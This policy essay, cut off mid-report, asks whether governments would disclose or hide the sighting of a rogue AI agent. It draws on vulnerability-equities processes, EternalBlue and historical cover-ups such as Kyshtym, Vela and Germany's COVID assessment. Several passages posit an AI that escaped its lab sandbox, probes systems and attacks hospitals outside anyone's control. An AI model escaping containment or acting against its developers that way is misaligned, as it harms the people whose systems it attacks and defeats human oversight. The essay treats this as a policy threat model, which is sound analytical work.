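The American government already has a procedure for a narrower version of this conflict. In the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), which dates from 2010, agencies with opposed interests decide together whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. The White House published a charter for it, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, on 15 November 2017. According to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017), experts had been demanding more openness, especially since a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked a collection of NSA hacking tools.

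The charter favours disclosure "absent a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. A case goes through these steps:

1. An agency learns of a flaw that is new to the government and not publicly known. It notifies the secretariat, which the NSA runs, "as soon as is practicable", and recommends disclosing the flaw or keeping it.
2. The secretariat tells the other members within one business day.
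3. Any member with a stake in the flaw has five business days to agree or object. If somebody objects, the agencies concerned have seven business days to talk it over.
4. If they still disagree, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if it can't reach consensus. A member that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.
5. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that submitted the flaw tells the maker, within seven business days where possible. If the decision is to keep it, the board looks at it again every year.

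The board meets monthly, or sooner in an emergency. A contested case could meet every deadline and still take about two months.

Ten departments and agencies sit on the board. The CIA and the Defense Department (which includes the NSA) have reason to want flaws for spying. The Treasury, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments have more to fear from attacks on American companies. The other members are the State and Justice departments, the White House budget office and ODNI. So the agencies that hack don't have a majority, though they usually know the most about the flaw.

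On the defensive side, members consider how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much harm it could do, and whether users would install a fix. Against these they weigh the flaw's value for intelligence or military operations, whether something else would do the same job, and whether disclosure would reveal sources or methods. They also consider relations with industry and foreign governments, and the charter assigns no weights to any of these factors.

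Some flaws never reach the board because an agency learned of them under an agreement with a foreign government or a contractor that limits what it can disclose, or because of another exception for sensitive operations. The details are in a classified annex. In an earlier case, in 2016, the FBI paid an outside firm to unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. It then said it couldn't submit the method for review because it hadn't bought the technical details.

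In the year to September 2023, the government disclosed 39 flaws to makers or the public, according to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 came from reconsidering older cases. ODNI did not know how many of the 39 the makers had fixed. Zetter explains in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that the number of flaws submitted, and the number that agencies excluded from review, go to the intelligence committees of Congress in a classified report. Without those figures, the public can't tell whether the 39 were nearly all the flaws the government found or a small part of them.

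The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it didn't say how long it had used them first. Fortune (2016) reported that Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict, had used interviews, public documents and budget figures to estimate that the NSA was keeping only dozens of usable flaws. Most of his audience had guessed hundreds. If Healey was right, the NSA didn't have the enormous stockpile many people imagined, at least then, though a few dozen good flaws can still do a lot of damage.

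### The British process

GCHQ and its defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published an outline of the British equities process on 29 November 2018. They acknowledged that they keep some security flaws secret when they judge that secrecy better serves national security. IT Pro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* quotes Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, as saying there had to be "a very good reason not to" disclose.

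A technical panel drawn from the intelligence agencies considers a flaw first. Harder cases go to an Equity Board and then to an oversight committee, and officials review each decision to keep a flaw secret within a year of making it. The board's chair is usually from the NCSC and answers to its chief executive, according to the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*. IPCO, which oversees the British agencies' use of surveillance powers, sent observers to a board meeting that year. IPCO describes disclosure as the starting position, and *The Equities Process*, also by IPCO, gives an "overriding" national security benefit as the test for keeping a flaw secret.

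The chair is therefore likely to be a defender, but one who works for the same organisation as the hackers. Other departments attend "as required", whereas the American board gives ten departments a permanent seat. SecurityWeek noted that GCHQ has no public duty to report on the process. Each country's process also exempts flaws that the other country has shared with it. If GCHQ found a flaw in Microsoft's software by watching a rogue AI and passed it to the NSA, the American board wouldn't consider it, and Microsoft would hear about it only if the British decided to disclose it.

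### Where a sighting would fall

Both processes cover software flaws, not sightings of rogue AI. If a rogue AI breaks into a ministry through an unknown flaw in Windows, the NSA should submit that flaw, unless an exception applies. The board could then vote to tell Microsoft. But nobody would have to submit the fact that a rogue AI was using the flaw, and the board would have no authority to publish it. That decision would stay with the officials who can declassify intelligence.

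Even if an agency fully disclosed the flaw, the public might therefore not learn about the AI. GCHQ once reported a serious flaw to Microsoft without saying how the agency had found it. Lawfare published an analysis of several possible explanations, including that GCHQ had caught someone else using the flaw. Microsoft could fix it without knowing which explanation was true. An agency might report a rogue AI's zero-day to Microsoft in the same way, and the flaw would add one to the published count for the year.

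Many intrusions wouldn't produce even that much, because the American charter excludes badly configured equipment and the misuse of a product's normal features. An agent that gets in with a stolen password has exploited nothing that the board would review. A flaw in the laboratory sandbox that the AI escaped from would probably count as a software flaw, but the AI's tendency to look for such flaws probably wouldn't. A lawyer could argue, though, that a model is an information system and that this tendency is a weakness in it.

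A newer European rule could encourage an agency that wanted to keep its sighting of the agent secret to report only the flaw. Since 11 September 2026, companies selling digital products in the European Union have had 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning about a flaw that someone is actively exploiting. If the NSA told a company about the agent as well as the flaw, the news could reach European officials the next day.

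### What changed in 2026

AI models now find so many software flaws that governments have started setting up new systems to handle them. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency for cyber defence. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate finding flaws and distributing fixes, and companies take part voluntarily. The White House has since created it under the name Gold Eagle (Wiley, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, 2026). Experts quickly called the government's promises overblown, though they thought the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to fix first (Geller, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026).

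The order doesn't specify how flaws found by AI should be reported to the people who need to fix them. disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026) called this omission "the story". The order also doesn't change how sightings of rogue AI are handled, since a clearinghouse for flaws has no obvious place for them. And it involves the NSA, which conducts attacks as well as defending against them, in a project that depends on companies sharing information voluntarily.

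No amendment to the VEP charter appears to have been made public. In September, *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) still argued that the coming increase in flaws requires changes to how the government keeps them for hacking. Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cyber official, wants disclosure to become a coordinated national and international effort, according to the abstract reproduced in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026). Reviewing so many flaws would be a practical problem. If the NSA found 1,000 new flaws a year with AI, a board that met monthly would have to consider more than 80 at each meeting.

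### EternalBlue

Critics of hoarding nearly always cite EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. Former officials told The Washington Post in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years. One compared it to "fishing with dynamite". Some officials had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft, but the NSA kept it secret because the tool produced extraordinarily good intelligence.

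The Shadow Brokers appeared in August 2016 with a batch of stolen NSA tools, and in January 2017 they advertised some that targeted Windows. The NSA, by then aware of the theft, warned Microsoft, which released a fix on 14 March. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. On 12 May, attackers whom the United States and Britain later linked to North Korea used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts. In June, NotPetya used the same tool and did more damage, by some estimates $10 billion.

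This history shows that an agency can keep a dangerous secret for years because it is useful, and can badly misjudge the risk, since the secret was lost through theft rather than someone else discovering the flaw. The warning to Microsoft helped, but many organisations still hadn't installed the fix two months later. If the NSA had warned Microsoft in 2012, most of them would probably have replaced or updated their vulnerable machines by 2017.

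The five years of intelligence may have saved lives, as a defender of the NSA could argue, but the hospitals suffered much of the harm and had no say. An agency that left a rogue AI running for its intelligence would be taking a similar risk with other people's computers. Unlike the NSA's weapon, the AI could do harm without anyone stealing it first.

### How long a secret flaw lasts

Whether hoarding a software flaw makes sense depends partly on how soon somebody else will find it. If nobody else will, keeping it secret does other people little harm, apart from the risk of theft. The RAND Corporation's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied more than 200 zero-day attacks that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. These lasted 6.9 years on average before the flaw became publicly known. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter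 lasted more than nine and a half years. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection each year.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reported a much higher rate. It examined more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android phones and other widely used software, and estimated that two or more people independently found 15% to 20% of them within a year. RAND counted a flaw only once it became public, so it missed any that a foreign agency had found and kept secret. *Taking Stock* counted duplicate reports about popular programs that many people were searching, and an agency would probably choose flaws that are harder to find. The rate for an agency's own collection could plausibly lie between the two.

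The difference grows with time. The table assumes a constant yearly rate and a collection of 50 flaws, roughly what Healey's "dozens" suggests. The last row is a made-up example of what might happen if AI made discovery much easier.

| Yearly chance that somebody else finds a flaw | Found in the first year, out of 50 | Found within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 3 | 25% |
| 15% (Herr and colleagues, low) | 7 or 8 | 56% |
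| 20% (Herr and colleagues, high) | 10 | 67% |
| 50% (invented) | 25 | 97% |

At RAND's rate, an agency could keep a flaw secret for as long as the NSA kept EternalBlue with a three-in-four chance that nobody else would publish it. At the higher rates, someone else would probably publish the flaw within that time.

Both studies predate the models that now search for flaws. Six weeks after Anthropic gave selected organisations its Mythos model, they and other researchers had found more than 23,000 flaws in over 1,000 open-source projects (Cimpanu, 2026, *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. In *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse* (2026), Rob Joyce, who issued the VEP charter as the White House's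 cyber coordinator, expected adversaries to have abilities like Mythos's within 18 months at most. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws, has traditionally given makers 90 days before publishing. It will allow 60 days from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*).

IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) points out that keeping a flaw secret protects less and less if several models can find it, but adds that a state with enough computing power could find new flaws in a particular target's software whenever it needed them. That would make a stockpile of flaws less valuable without making hacking less valuable. An agency would also lose less by disclosing each flaw, so it would have less reason to keep it secret.

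Fixing flaws is slow, however. By 22 May, Anthropic had formally reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. A flaw can remain exploitable for months after the software's maker learns about it, so an agency might get some use out of a rogue AI's zero-days even after disclosing them.

### Watching other people's intruders

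The evidence about flaws is indirect, because a rogue AI would be more like an intruder than a flaw. Leaked documents offer a closer comparison, since they show what agencies did when they found someone else's hackers at work.

In April 2017, the Shadow Brokers published tools that included scripts NSA hackers ran after breaking into a computer, to check whether another state's hackers were already there. The CrySyS Lab, a security research group at the Budapest University of Technology and Economics, studied the scripts in *Territorial Dispute* (2018). The scripts searched for traces of about 45 groups or families of malicious software. Depending on the results, the operator might see an instruction to pull back or ask for help, and the scripts labelled some of the software as friendly. CrySyS matched some of the traces to known groups, but others matched nothing that researchers had publicly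 described.

The NSA was years ahead in some cases. The journalist Kim Zetter reported in The Intercept that the agency seems to have been tracking one group, Dark Hotel, in 2011, about three years before security companies exposed it. Even with the leaked scripts to guide him, the researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade did not identify another of the 45 until 2020, three years after the leak. It was a previously unknown operation, which he named Nazar.

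The NSA has known about foreign intruders for years without telling the public, and in principle it could do the same with a rogue AI. The scripts don't show why it kept quiet. It may have been protecting its sources or warning victims and allies privately. A script with two or three file names also doesn't show that the NSA knew much about the group behind them. The NSA's operators mainly needed to know whether a rival might notice them.

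A second set of documents, leaked by Edward Snowden and published by The Intercept in 2015, shows agencies benefiting from someone else's hacking. Around 2010, Canada's signals intelligence agency and staff at Menwith Hill, an NSA base in England, discovered unknown hackers stealing emails and began reading the stolen emails themselves. Spying through another intruder's access in this way is called fourth-party collection. The victims included Indian diplomats and Tibetan and Uyghur activists, whose emails also interested the agencies. No evidence has come to light that the agencies warned the victims.

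This is the best evidence for the view that offensive interests could lead agencies to keep a sighting secret. The agencies found an intruder that they didn't control, whose owner they hadn't firmly identified, and they treated it as a source. A rogue AI would be even more convenient in one respect, because there would be no foreign government behind it to provoke if the eavesdropping were discovered. But the hackers in 2010 were probably stealing emails for a state, and they were unlikely to spread to the agencies' own networks by accident or to start doing something else entirely.

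Agencies have also given up this kind of advantage. In October 2019 the NSA and the NCSC jointly revealed that a Russian group called Turla had hijacked the tools and servers of Iranian hackers to spy on dozens of countries. The agencies could have watched in silence, and perhaps they had done so for a while. Three months later the NSA made public that it had told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates. The flaw would have been valuable for spying. It isn't clear how typical these cases are, because agencies don't announce the secrets they keep.

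### The NSA's use of Mythos

The NSA now has its own source of software flaws found by AI. It was reportedly one of about 40 organisations to get early access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software. It used the model on its own systems before turning to Microsoft's, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) relayed a June 2026 Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. People familiar with the arrangement thought the model would be useful for breaking into networks in countries like China or Iran. It wasn't clear whether the engineers were helping with live operations or only setting the model up.

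The NSA reportedly moved quickly from testing its own defences to planning attacks, and a critic would expect it to use a captured rogue AI for attacks too. But an agency with Mythos has less need for a rogue AI, because it can look for flaws itself and choose where to look.

Agencies can lose access to a company's models, though. In June the administration told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, and Anthropic disabled the models for every customer. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026). An agency in that position might see some appeal in a model that no company could switch off. There's no evidence that anyone at the NSA has thought this way, and the agency has much easier ways to get a capable model than capturing a rogue one.

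### Why a rogue agent makes a poor weapon

The same tests gave the NSA a reason to be afraid. In *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026), a US official said that Mythos had identified flaws in highly secure government systems within hours, though this didn't mean the model could exploit them in that time. Senator Mark Warner had gone further, saying that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and attributed this to the head of the NSA. The official's version is more careful, but either would be alarming if the next model to probe those systems is not under anyone's control. That model wouldn't have to be Mythos, since more than 100 security experts and executives wrote that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at this work (Associated Press, 2026).

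A stockpiled software flaw does nothing until somebody uses it, and the agency can choose the target and the timing or never use it at all. A rogue agent makes its own choices. It might move from an Iranian ministry to an American hospital within a day, and the agency would be unable to call it back. If the agent's victims or a security company disclosed its existence first, the agency would lose its advantage and have to explain what it had known.

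The agent's zero-days are also poor candidates for hoarding. American officials have long justified keeping a flaw secret by arguing that "nobody but us" could use it. A flaw that the agency learned about by watching an AI use it fails that test. The VEP's criteria also include how likely others are to discover a flaw, and the AI has already discovered this one. If the board applied its criteria honestly, it would disclose most of these flaws quickly.

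A copy of the model has a different problem, which is that its developer has already failed to control it once. The NSA might study the copy safely on an isolated machine, but using it for hacking would require a network connection, and the agency could then lose control of it as the developer did.

These are good reasons for an agency to want the agent stopped, especially when the agent has reached American or British systems, but they are weaker reasons to tell the public. The NSA could add the agent's known addresses and techniques to secret filters on government networks and keep watching it everywhere else. That would make the Pentagon somewhat safer but could leave a hospital with an unfixed flaw it didn't know about.

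## The view that governments would hide a sighting for political reasons

Presidents and prime ministers decide what the public hears about intelligence agencies' most important findings. If the NSA spotted a rogue AI, a political leader may worry that people will panic, that the news will sink AI companies the economy depends on, that voters will ask who approved the model, or that accusing another country will start a crisis. The leader may not care how the NSA spotted the AI or whether the agency's hackers could learn anything from it. In all of these cases the secret is the fact that the AI is loose, so a tearline doesn't help, because it conceals only the source.

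The difference between this motive and the protection of sources would show if a university found the same AI in its own logs and told officials they were free to publish. A government that was only protecting a wiretap would then have no reason to object, whereas one that was protecting itself would object as much as before.

In the inequality used earlier, publishing was worthwhile when the expected benefit of a warning, p × H, exceeded the expected loss of the source, q × V. A political leader adds a political cost, C:

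p × H > q × V + C

Careful editing can reduce q but not C. C can also be negative, because exposing a rival's blunder may be popular, and politics then favours disclosure. American officials are not allowed to classify information to prevent embarrassment, but they are allowed to classify it to protect foreign relations, so a government with a political motive for secrecy often has a lawful reason as well.

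Governments have faced similar choices about a nuclear accident, a suspected nuclear test and the origin of a pandemic.

### The Kyshtym accident, 1957

On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a Soviet nuclear weapons plant near the town of Kyshtym in the Urals. Its cooling system had failed unnoticed, and the waste heated up until it burst the tank's 160-ton concrete cover. Radioactive material settled over about 20,000 square kilometres, home to 270,000 people, according to Thomas Rabl's 2012 article for the Environment & Society Portal. The authorities evacuated and demolished more than 20 villages without saying why.

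The CIA heard about an accident within eight months. In a teletype of 23 May 1958, it reported that Soviet employees and visitors at the Brussels world's fair had independently mentioned an accidental atomic explosion, which they placed in the spring of 1958. According to Rabl, informants and aerial photographs had given the agency a clear picture by 1960. It told the public nothing. In November 1976 an exiled Soviet biochemist, Zhores Medvedev, described the disaster in *New Scientist*. A year later an American campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, used the Freedom of Information Act to get 14 CIA documents, with passages removed. NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster* reports that the CIA withheld 15 more, mainly on national security grounds. The Soviet government first admitted the explosion in June 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge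 1957 Accident*.

Rabl writes that the CIA kept quiet to protect the image of the young nuclear industry and to avoid questions about Hanford, the American government's nuclear site in Washington State. He cites no document that shows this. The closest document is a memo to the agency's director, the CIA's *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978). The director's panel of nuclear advisers had suggested publishing an unclassified account, but his staff recommended against it because Americans were arguing fiercely about the safety of nuclear power and the storage of radioactive waste, and the CIA could "get caught in the middle of this one".

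The memo gives a political reason for secrecy, unrelated to protecting sources. But it doesn't fit the charge that the CIA was shielding the nuclear industry. The memo's writers thought that Medvedev and the newspapers had greatly exaggerated the accident, and the purpose of publishing would have been to calm people. If they were right, publication would have helped the industry, while silence let the frightening version keep circulating. They seem to have been protecting the agency. The memo also dates from two decades after the accident, so it can't show why the CIA said nothing in 1958 or 1960, when it had informants and spy flights to protect.

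They were wrong to call a massive explosion in a waste store "a scientifically incredible event", because one had happened. Soviet records released after 1991 showed that American scientists had badly misjudged the disaster and that Medvedev was much closer to the truth, according to *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019). Scientists outside the government might have corrected the CIA earlier if they had seen its evidence. Even the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees the safety of American reactors, seems to have had little information. Its delegation to the Soviet Union showed Soviet officials a *New York Times* article about the accident and asked whether it was true. The officials replied that they knew nothing of such incidents. An agency that kept a rogue AI secret might misjudge it in the same way, and the engineers best able to learn from the escape might not hear of it.

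### The flash over the South Atlantic, 1979

On the night of 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite designed to spot nuclear tests recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic that looked like a small nuclear explosion. The suspects were South Africa and Israel. *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) shows from declassified files that within days American officials had told Britain and arranged to tell France, West Germany and Australia. The congressional intelligence committees also knew, but the public did not.

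Some of the reasons are on record. The British worried that a leak would disrupt talks in London about the future of Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. Gerard Smith, President Carter's envoy on the spread of nuclear weapons, expected African states to press for wider sanctions against South Africa. Burr and Cohen think Israel was the more politically sensitive suspect. Carter had overseen the signing of a peace treaty between Egypt and Israel six months earlier. Proof of an Israeli test could have wrecked the treaty and forced him to choose between punishing Israel and ignoring American law.

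Protecting the satellite was a minor concern by comparison, since the United States had never hidden that it used satellites to look for nuclear tests. South African officials later asked the American ambassador why Washington hadn't approached them privately right after the flash. He noted that the true reason was South Africa's status as a prime suspect, but that a more diplomatic answer was that the information came from a sensitive system and Washington had needed to verify it. A government hiding a sighting of rogue AI could give the same excuse, and it would often be partly true.

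By 10 October a State Department official was warning that continued silence could bring charges of a cover-up. On 23 October Smith, who expected a damaging leak, proposed consulting Congress, allies and South Africa first. The story reached the press two days later, 33 days after the flash. The State Department then confirmed that it was investigating a possible low-yield explosion.

A panel of three scientists working for the CIA found the signals consistent with a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, and one of them, Richard Garwin, put the odds at two to one in favour. The White House then convened a larger panel under Jack Ruina of MIT, which started work on 1 November. It suggested that sunlight had glinted off a small meteoroid or a piece of debris near the satellite, and concluded that the signal was "probably not from a nuclear explosion". But Carter wrote in his diary in February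 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested a bomb. That June a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency called the Ruina report a "white wash, due to political considerations". He pointed to underwater sound recordings that the panel did not have in full.

The White House had technical reasons, apart from any wish to save a treaty, to explain the flash as a glint. The satellite was more than two years past its design life, its two light sensors disagreed, and air-sampling flights found no fallout. Scientists in New Zealand thought they had found some in rainwater, then discovered that their sample was contaminated. Garwin joined Ruina's panel and changed his mind, for reasons nobody has fully explained. An interagency study that December treated the flash as a nuclear test, but only because the National Security Council had asked its writers to assume so,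 according to the US Director of Central Intelligence's *Interagency Intelligence Memorandum* (1979). On the whole, the evidence now leans towards a test. A 2017 reassessment by Christopher Wright and Lars-Erik De Geer, described in *The Vela Incident*, found the double flash consistent with a nuclear explosion, and Burr and Cohen also favour that explanation.

The administration treated the two panels' findings about the flash very differently. In January 1980 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance agreed that the reassuring conclusion should go to the public, and he used it to justify reopening nuclear talks with South Africa. The CIA panel's conclusion was not published until 2016. Because the cause of the flash was uncertain, officials could favor the far more convenient answer without ordering any scientist to lie.

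A president would probably have the same choice after a sighting of a rogue AI. The agency would have network traffic that could come from either a rogue AI or a careful criminal, and the president could ask a panel to look for explanations other than a rogue AI. Even if the panel were honest, its review might give the president several months without public pressure.

### The German assessment of COVID-19, 2020

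In 2020 the office of Chancellor Angela Merkel asked Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, to look into the origin of COVID-19. The BND combined public research with material from Chinese institutions, some of it unpublished. *COVID pandemic likely unleashed by lab mishap* (Jones, 2025) reports that the BND judged that the virus had probably escaped by accident from a laboratory in Wuhan, and put the likelihood at 80% to 95%. The BBC's *German spy agency 'believed Covid likely started in lab'* gives 80% to 90% and says the BND had no definitive proof. Scientists still disagree about the origin.

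Very few people knew about the finding. Merkel's successor, Olaf Scholz, heard about it from the head of the BND soon after taking office in December 2021, but the parliamentary panel that oversees the intelligence services was not told, according to the German medical site DocCheck. Jens Spahn, the health minister in 2020, says he learned of it from the press. The BND told the CIA in autumn 2024, and around the end of that year the government asked outside scientists to review the work. *Die Zeit* and *Süddeutsche Zeitung* published the story on 12 March 2025.

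They reported that the authorities had wanted to avoid causing panic at home and a diplomatic crisis with Beijing. Merkel's office rejected the accusation of a cover-up, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Merkel denies covering up report on Covid-19 origins* (2025). In the Deutscher Bundestag's *Medienberichterstattung Laborthese SARS-CoV II* (2025), the oversight panel noted that the government disputed some points of the press account, but thought the panel should have heard much earlier what the BND was investigating. It also called on the government to inform the public once the review was over.

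The government has never given its reasons for the original decision. When members of parliament asked in 2025, it refused to confirm or deny that the assessment existed, citing the BND's methods, sources and relations with foreign services. It would not even put an answer in parliament's secure reading room, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Laborursprung des SARS-CoV-2-Virus* (2025).

The BND was franker in court. A newspaper publisher had sued for answers to several questions, including when the BND had briefed the chancellery, and lost in April 2025. The judges accepted that answering could expose sources. They also accepted that disclosing the alleged findings could have serious economic and political repercussions for relations with China (Schmitz-Berndt, 2025, *Federal Administrative Court*). This is strong evidence that German officials regarded the finding itself as dangerous,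 regardless of its source. It is weaker evidence about 2020, because the court was ruling on a disclosure in 2025.

A government could publish a conclusion like this without revealing its sources, as the CIA did in January 2025. It announced that COVID-19 had most likely come from a laboratory, but said it had low confidence in that assessment (Klepper, 2025, *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*). Both the American and German cases implicated China. But the United States had less to fear from China's anger than Germany did, the CIA had a new director who wanted the assessment released, and Congress had voted in 2023 to force the release of intelligence on the subject.

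Spahn defends the silence by arguing that knowing where the virus came from would not have changed the public health measures. That may be largely right for a virus, but knowing a rogue AI's origin is more useful, because the people who trained a model know its weaknesses, can recognise its output and may have copies on which to test countermeasures. Hiding the owner's name to avoid a diplomatic row could therefore slow the response.

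The public would also have had no way to assess the estimate without the evidence behind it. Christian Drosten, a virologist among the outside reviewers, was impressed by the BND's summary but said he couldn't judge it scientifically without the underlying data, which the reviewers had not received, according to blue News' *Investigation into the origins of the coronavirus pandemic should be shared* (2025). A chancellor who announced "80% to 95%" in 2020 would have started a quarrel with China that nobody could settle. That could justify withholding the figure from the public, but withholding it from the health minister and the oversight panel is harder to defend.

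### Why rivals keep each other's secrets

Fear of a crisis can make sense even when a rival is plainly at fault. Austin Carson, who also co-wrote the study of nuclear disclosures described earlier, argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that governments often say nothing after catching a rival fighting covertly because leaders on both sides want to keep a limited war from growing. Once the rival's part is public, hawks at home demand retaliation, and the rival can't back down without humiliation. If both governments pretend the rival isn't involved, each can hold back and see that the other wants to do the same.

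The Korean War is his best-known example. Soviet pilots secretly flew against American aircraft in jets with Chinese or North Korean markings, and American eavesdroppers heard them speaking Russian on the radio. Washington kept this quiet because the public might have demanded war with the Soviet Union if it had learned that Soviet pilots were killing Americans. The theory also implies that a government will expose its rival when it sees little danger of escalation.

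Suppose the NSA discovers that a model from a Shanghai laboratory has escaped and is disabling computers in American hospitals. The Chinese government knows and is trying to stop it. If the president announces this, senators will call for sanctions or a retaliatory cyberattack, and many people won't believe the escape was an accident. Beijing may deny everything and stop cooperating. The president can instead say nothing in public, privately ask Beijing for help from the engineers who know the model, and offer discretion in exchange. By Carson's logic, the case for silence gets stronger as the damage gets worse and the relationship gets tenser.

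The Korean case differs from a rogue AI in some ways. Moscow ordered its pilots to stay away from the front line, which contained both the secret and the war, but nobody can give a rogue AI that order. Silence in Korea also depended on a few people in two governments, whereas the hospitals and their security firms would hold their own evidence. And an escaped model is an accident rather than a policy, so if the rival admits it early, the two governments might present it as a shared emergency, with less risk of escalation than if the secret leaked during the next crisis.

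Governments also have a political reason to disclose a sighting, which is to embarrass a rival. Reagan readily did so in 1983, when he broadcast the words of the Soviet pilot who had shot down a Korean airliner. Yet the United States did not publicize the explosion of a Soviet waste tank at Kyshtym, though it happened at the height of the Cold War and would have made excellent propaganda. Carson's theory doesn't explain that silence very well either, since an accident deep inside the Soviet Union was unlikely to start a war. The CIA may have been unsure of its facts, or may have thought that protecting its sources mattered more than embarrassing the Soviets.

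### Which way politics pushes, by owner

If the AI came from a domestic company, politics mostly favours silence. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes the American government and the leading AI companies as increasingly dependent on each other. The government wants the companies to stay in business because they give it a strategic edge and support the stock market, and the companies accept considerable government control to stay in the race. Officials have also become involved in releases. By Leicht's account, they accepted Anthropic's Fable 5 only after long negotiations over its safeguards. Officials would share the blame if a model they had cleared escaped, and the opposition would point that out.

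That pressure has limits. The same government took Fable 5 off the market for a time, and an administration in a dispute with a company might be glad to publicize the company's failure. A president who wanted tougher rules for AI would also have a reason to publicize it. Some of the AI's victims might be abroad, and their governments would have no reason to protect an American company. If the White House expects those governments to disclose the incident, it would do better to disclose it first, as Smith advised in 1979. So unless very few outsiders can see the AI, the most likely result is probably a short silence while officials and the company agree on what to say.

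If the AI came from a rival state, politics could strongly favour either disclosure or silence. The United States would be tempted to publish when the harm is modest, the evidence is good and relations are already poor. It would be tempted to keep quiet during trade talks or a military standoff, or when the damage is so great that voters would demand revenge. A country that depends on the rival's trade would choose silence more often, as Germany apparently did. A government's eventual announcement might therefore reflect the state of its diplomacy as much as the facts about the AI. If the AI came from an ally's laboratory, the government might avoid confirming its origin. The Vela case suggests that a government will go to considerable trouble not to learn for certain that an ally has done something it would have to punish.

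C should be at its lowest when nobody can identify the owner, because there is nobody to offend or protect. Politics can still discourage disclosure, though. Leaders dislike announcing a danger that they can't explain or stop, and they may expect panic. Sociologists who study disasters have generally found that people panic less than officials fear, but the fear is enough to delay an announcement. The owner could also turn out to be a domestic company.

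Governments also have the most room to choose a convenient interpretation when the AI's owner is unknown. The AI might run on a freely downloadable model made in China, started by a person in Brazil and hosted in the Netherlands. A government could truthfully describe the AI's attacks as the work of unknown hackers using a Chinese model. That would warn the victims and might please voters, but it would omit the suspicion that no hacker is involved.

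None of these motives gives a leader much reason to forbid a private warning. The Carter administration told allies about the flash within days while keeping it from the public. A cloud provider that receives an address to block doesn't need to know whose AI it is, so C is small, though not zero, because the provider's staff may guess whose it is and tell others.

### Cases that became scandals

A sceptic can object that known cover-ups don't show how often governments hide what they learn. Kyshtym, Vela and the German assessment are well known because somebody concealed something and somebody else found out. Suppose governments learned of 100 such events, published 90 within a month and hid 10, all of which later came out. A historian of cover-ups would find 10 cases. The historian would also find 10 if governments had hidden all 100 and only 10 had come out.

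The objection is right that these cases can't show how often a government would hide a sighting, and it's easy to find a case where a government disclosed one. In September 1949 American aircraft picked up fallout from the first Soviet atomic bomb. President Truman announced the test about three weeks later, although the news alarmed the public and revealed that the United States could detect such tests. People seldom mention this case in discussions of secrecy because there was no scandal.

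Comparisons within a single case are more reliable. The Carter administration withheld the CIA panel's alarming conclusion and publicised the Ruina panel's reassuring one. Both conclusions concerned the same flash and relied on the same satellite, so neither the choice of case nor the protection of sources easily explains why the administration treated them differently. The German and American handling of COVID-19 offers a similar but weaker comparison, because the two agencies had different evidence and the CIA was much less sure of its conclusion.

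Governments can also look more open than they are, because the secrets they keep successfully don't get counted. The CIA's knowledge of the Kyshtym accident came out after campaigners requested its files, and they knew to ask only because an exile, Medvedev, had described the accident in a magazine. If an agency watched a rogue AI fail and told nobody, there might be nobody like Medvedev to publicize it.

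## The view that agencies would disclose, and the Ukraine precedent

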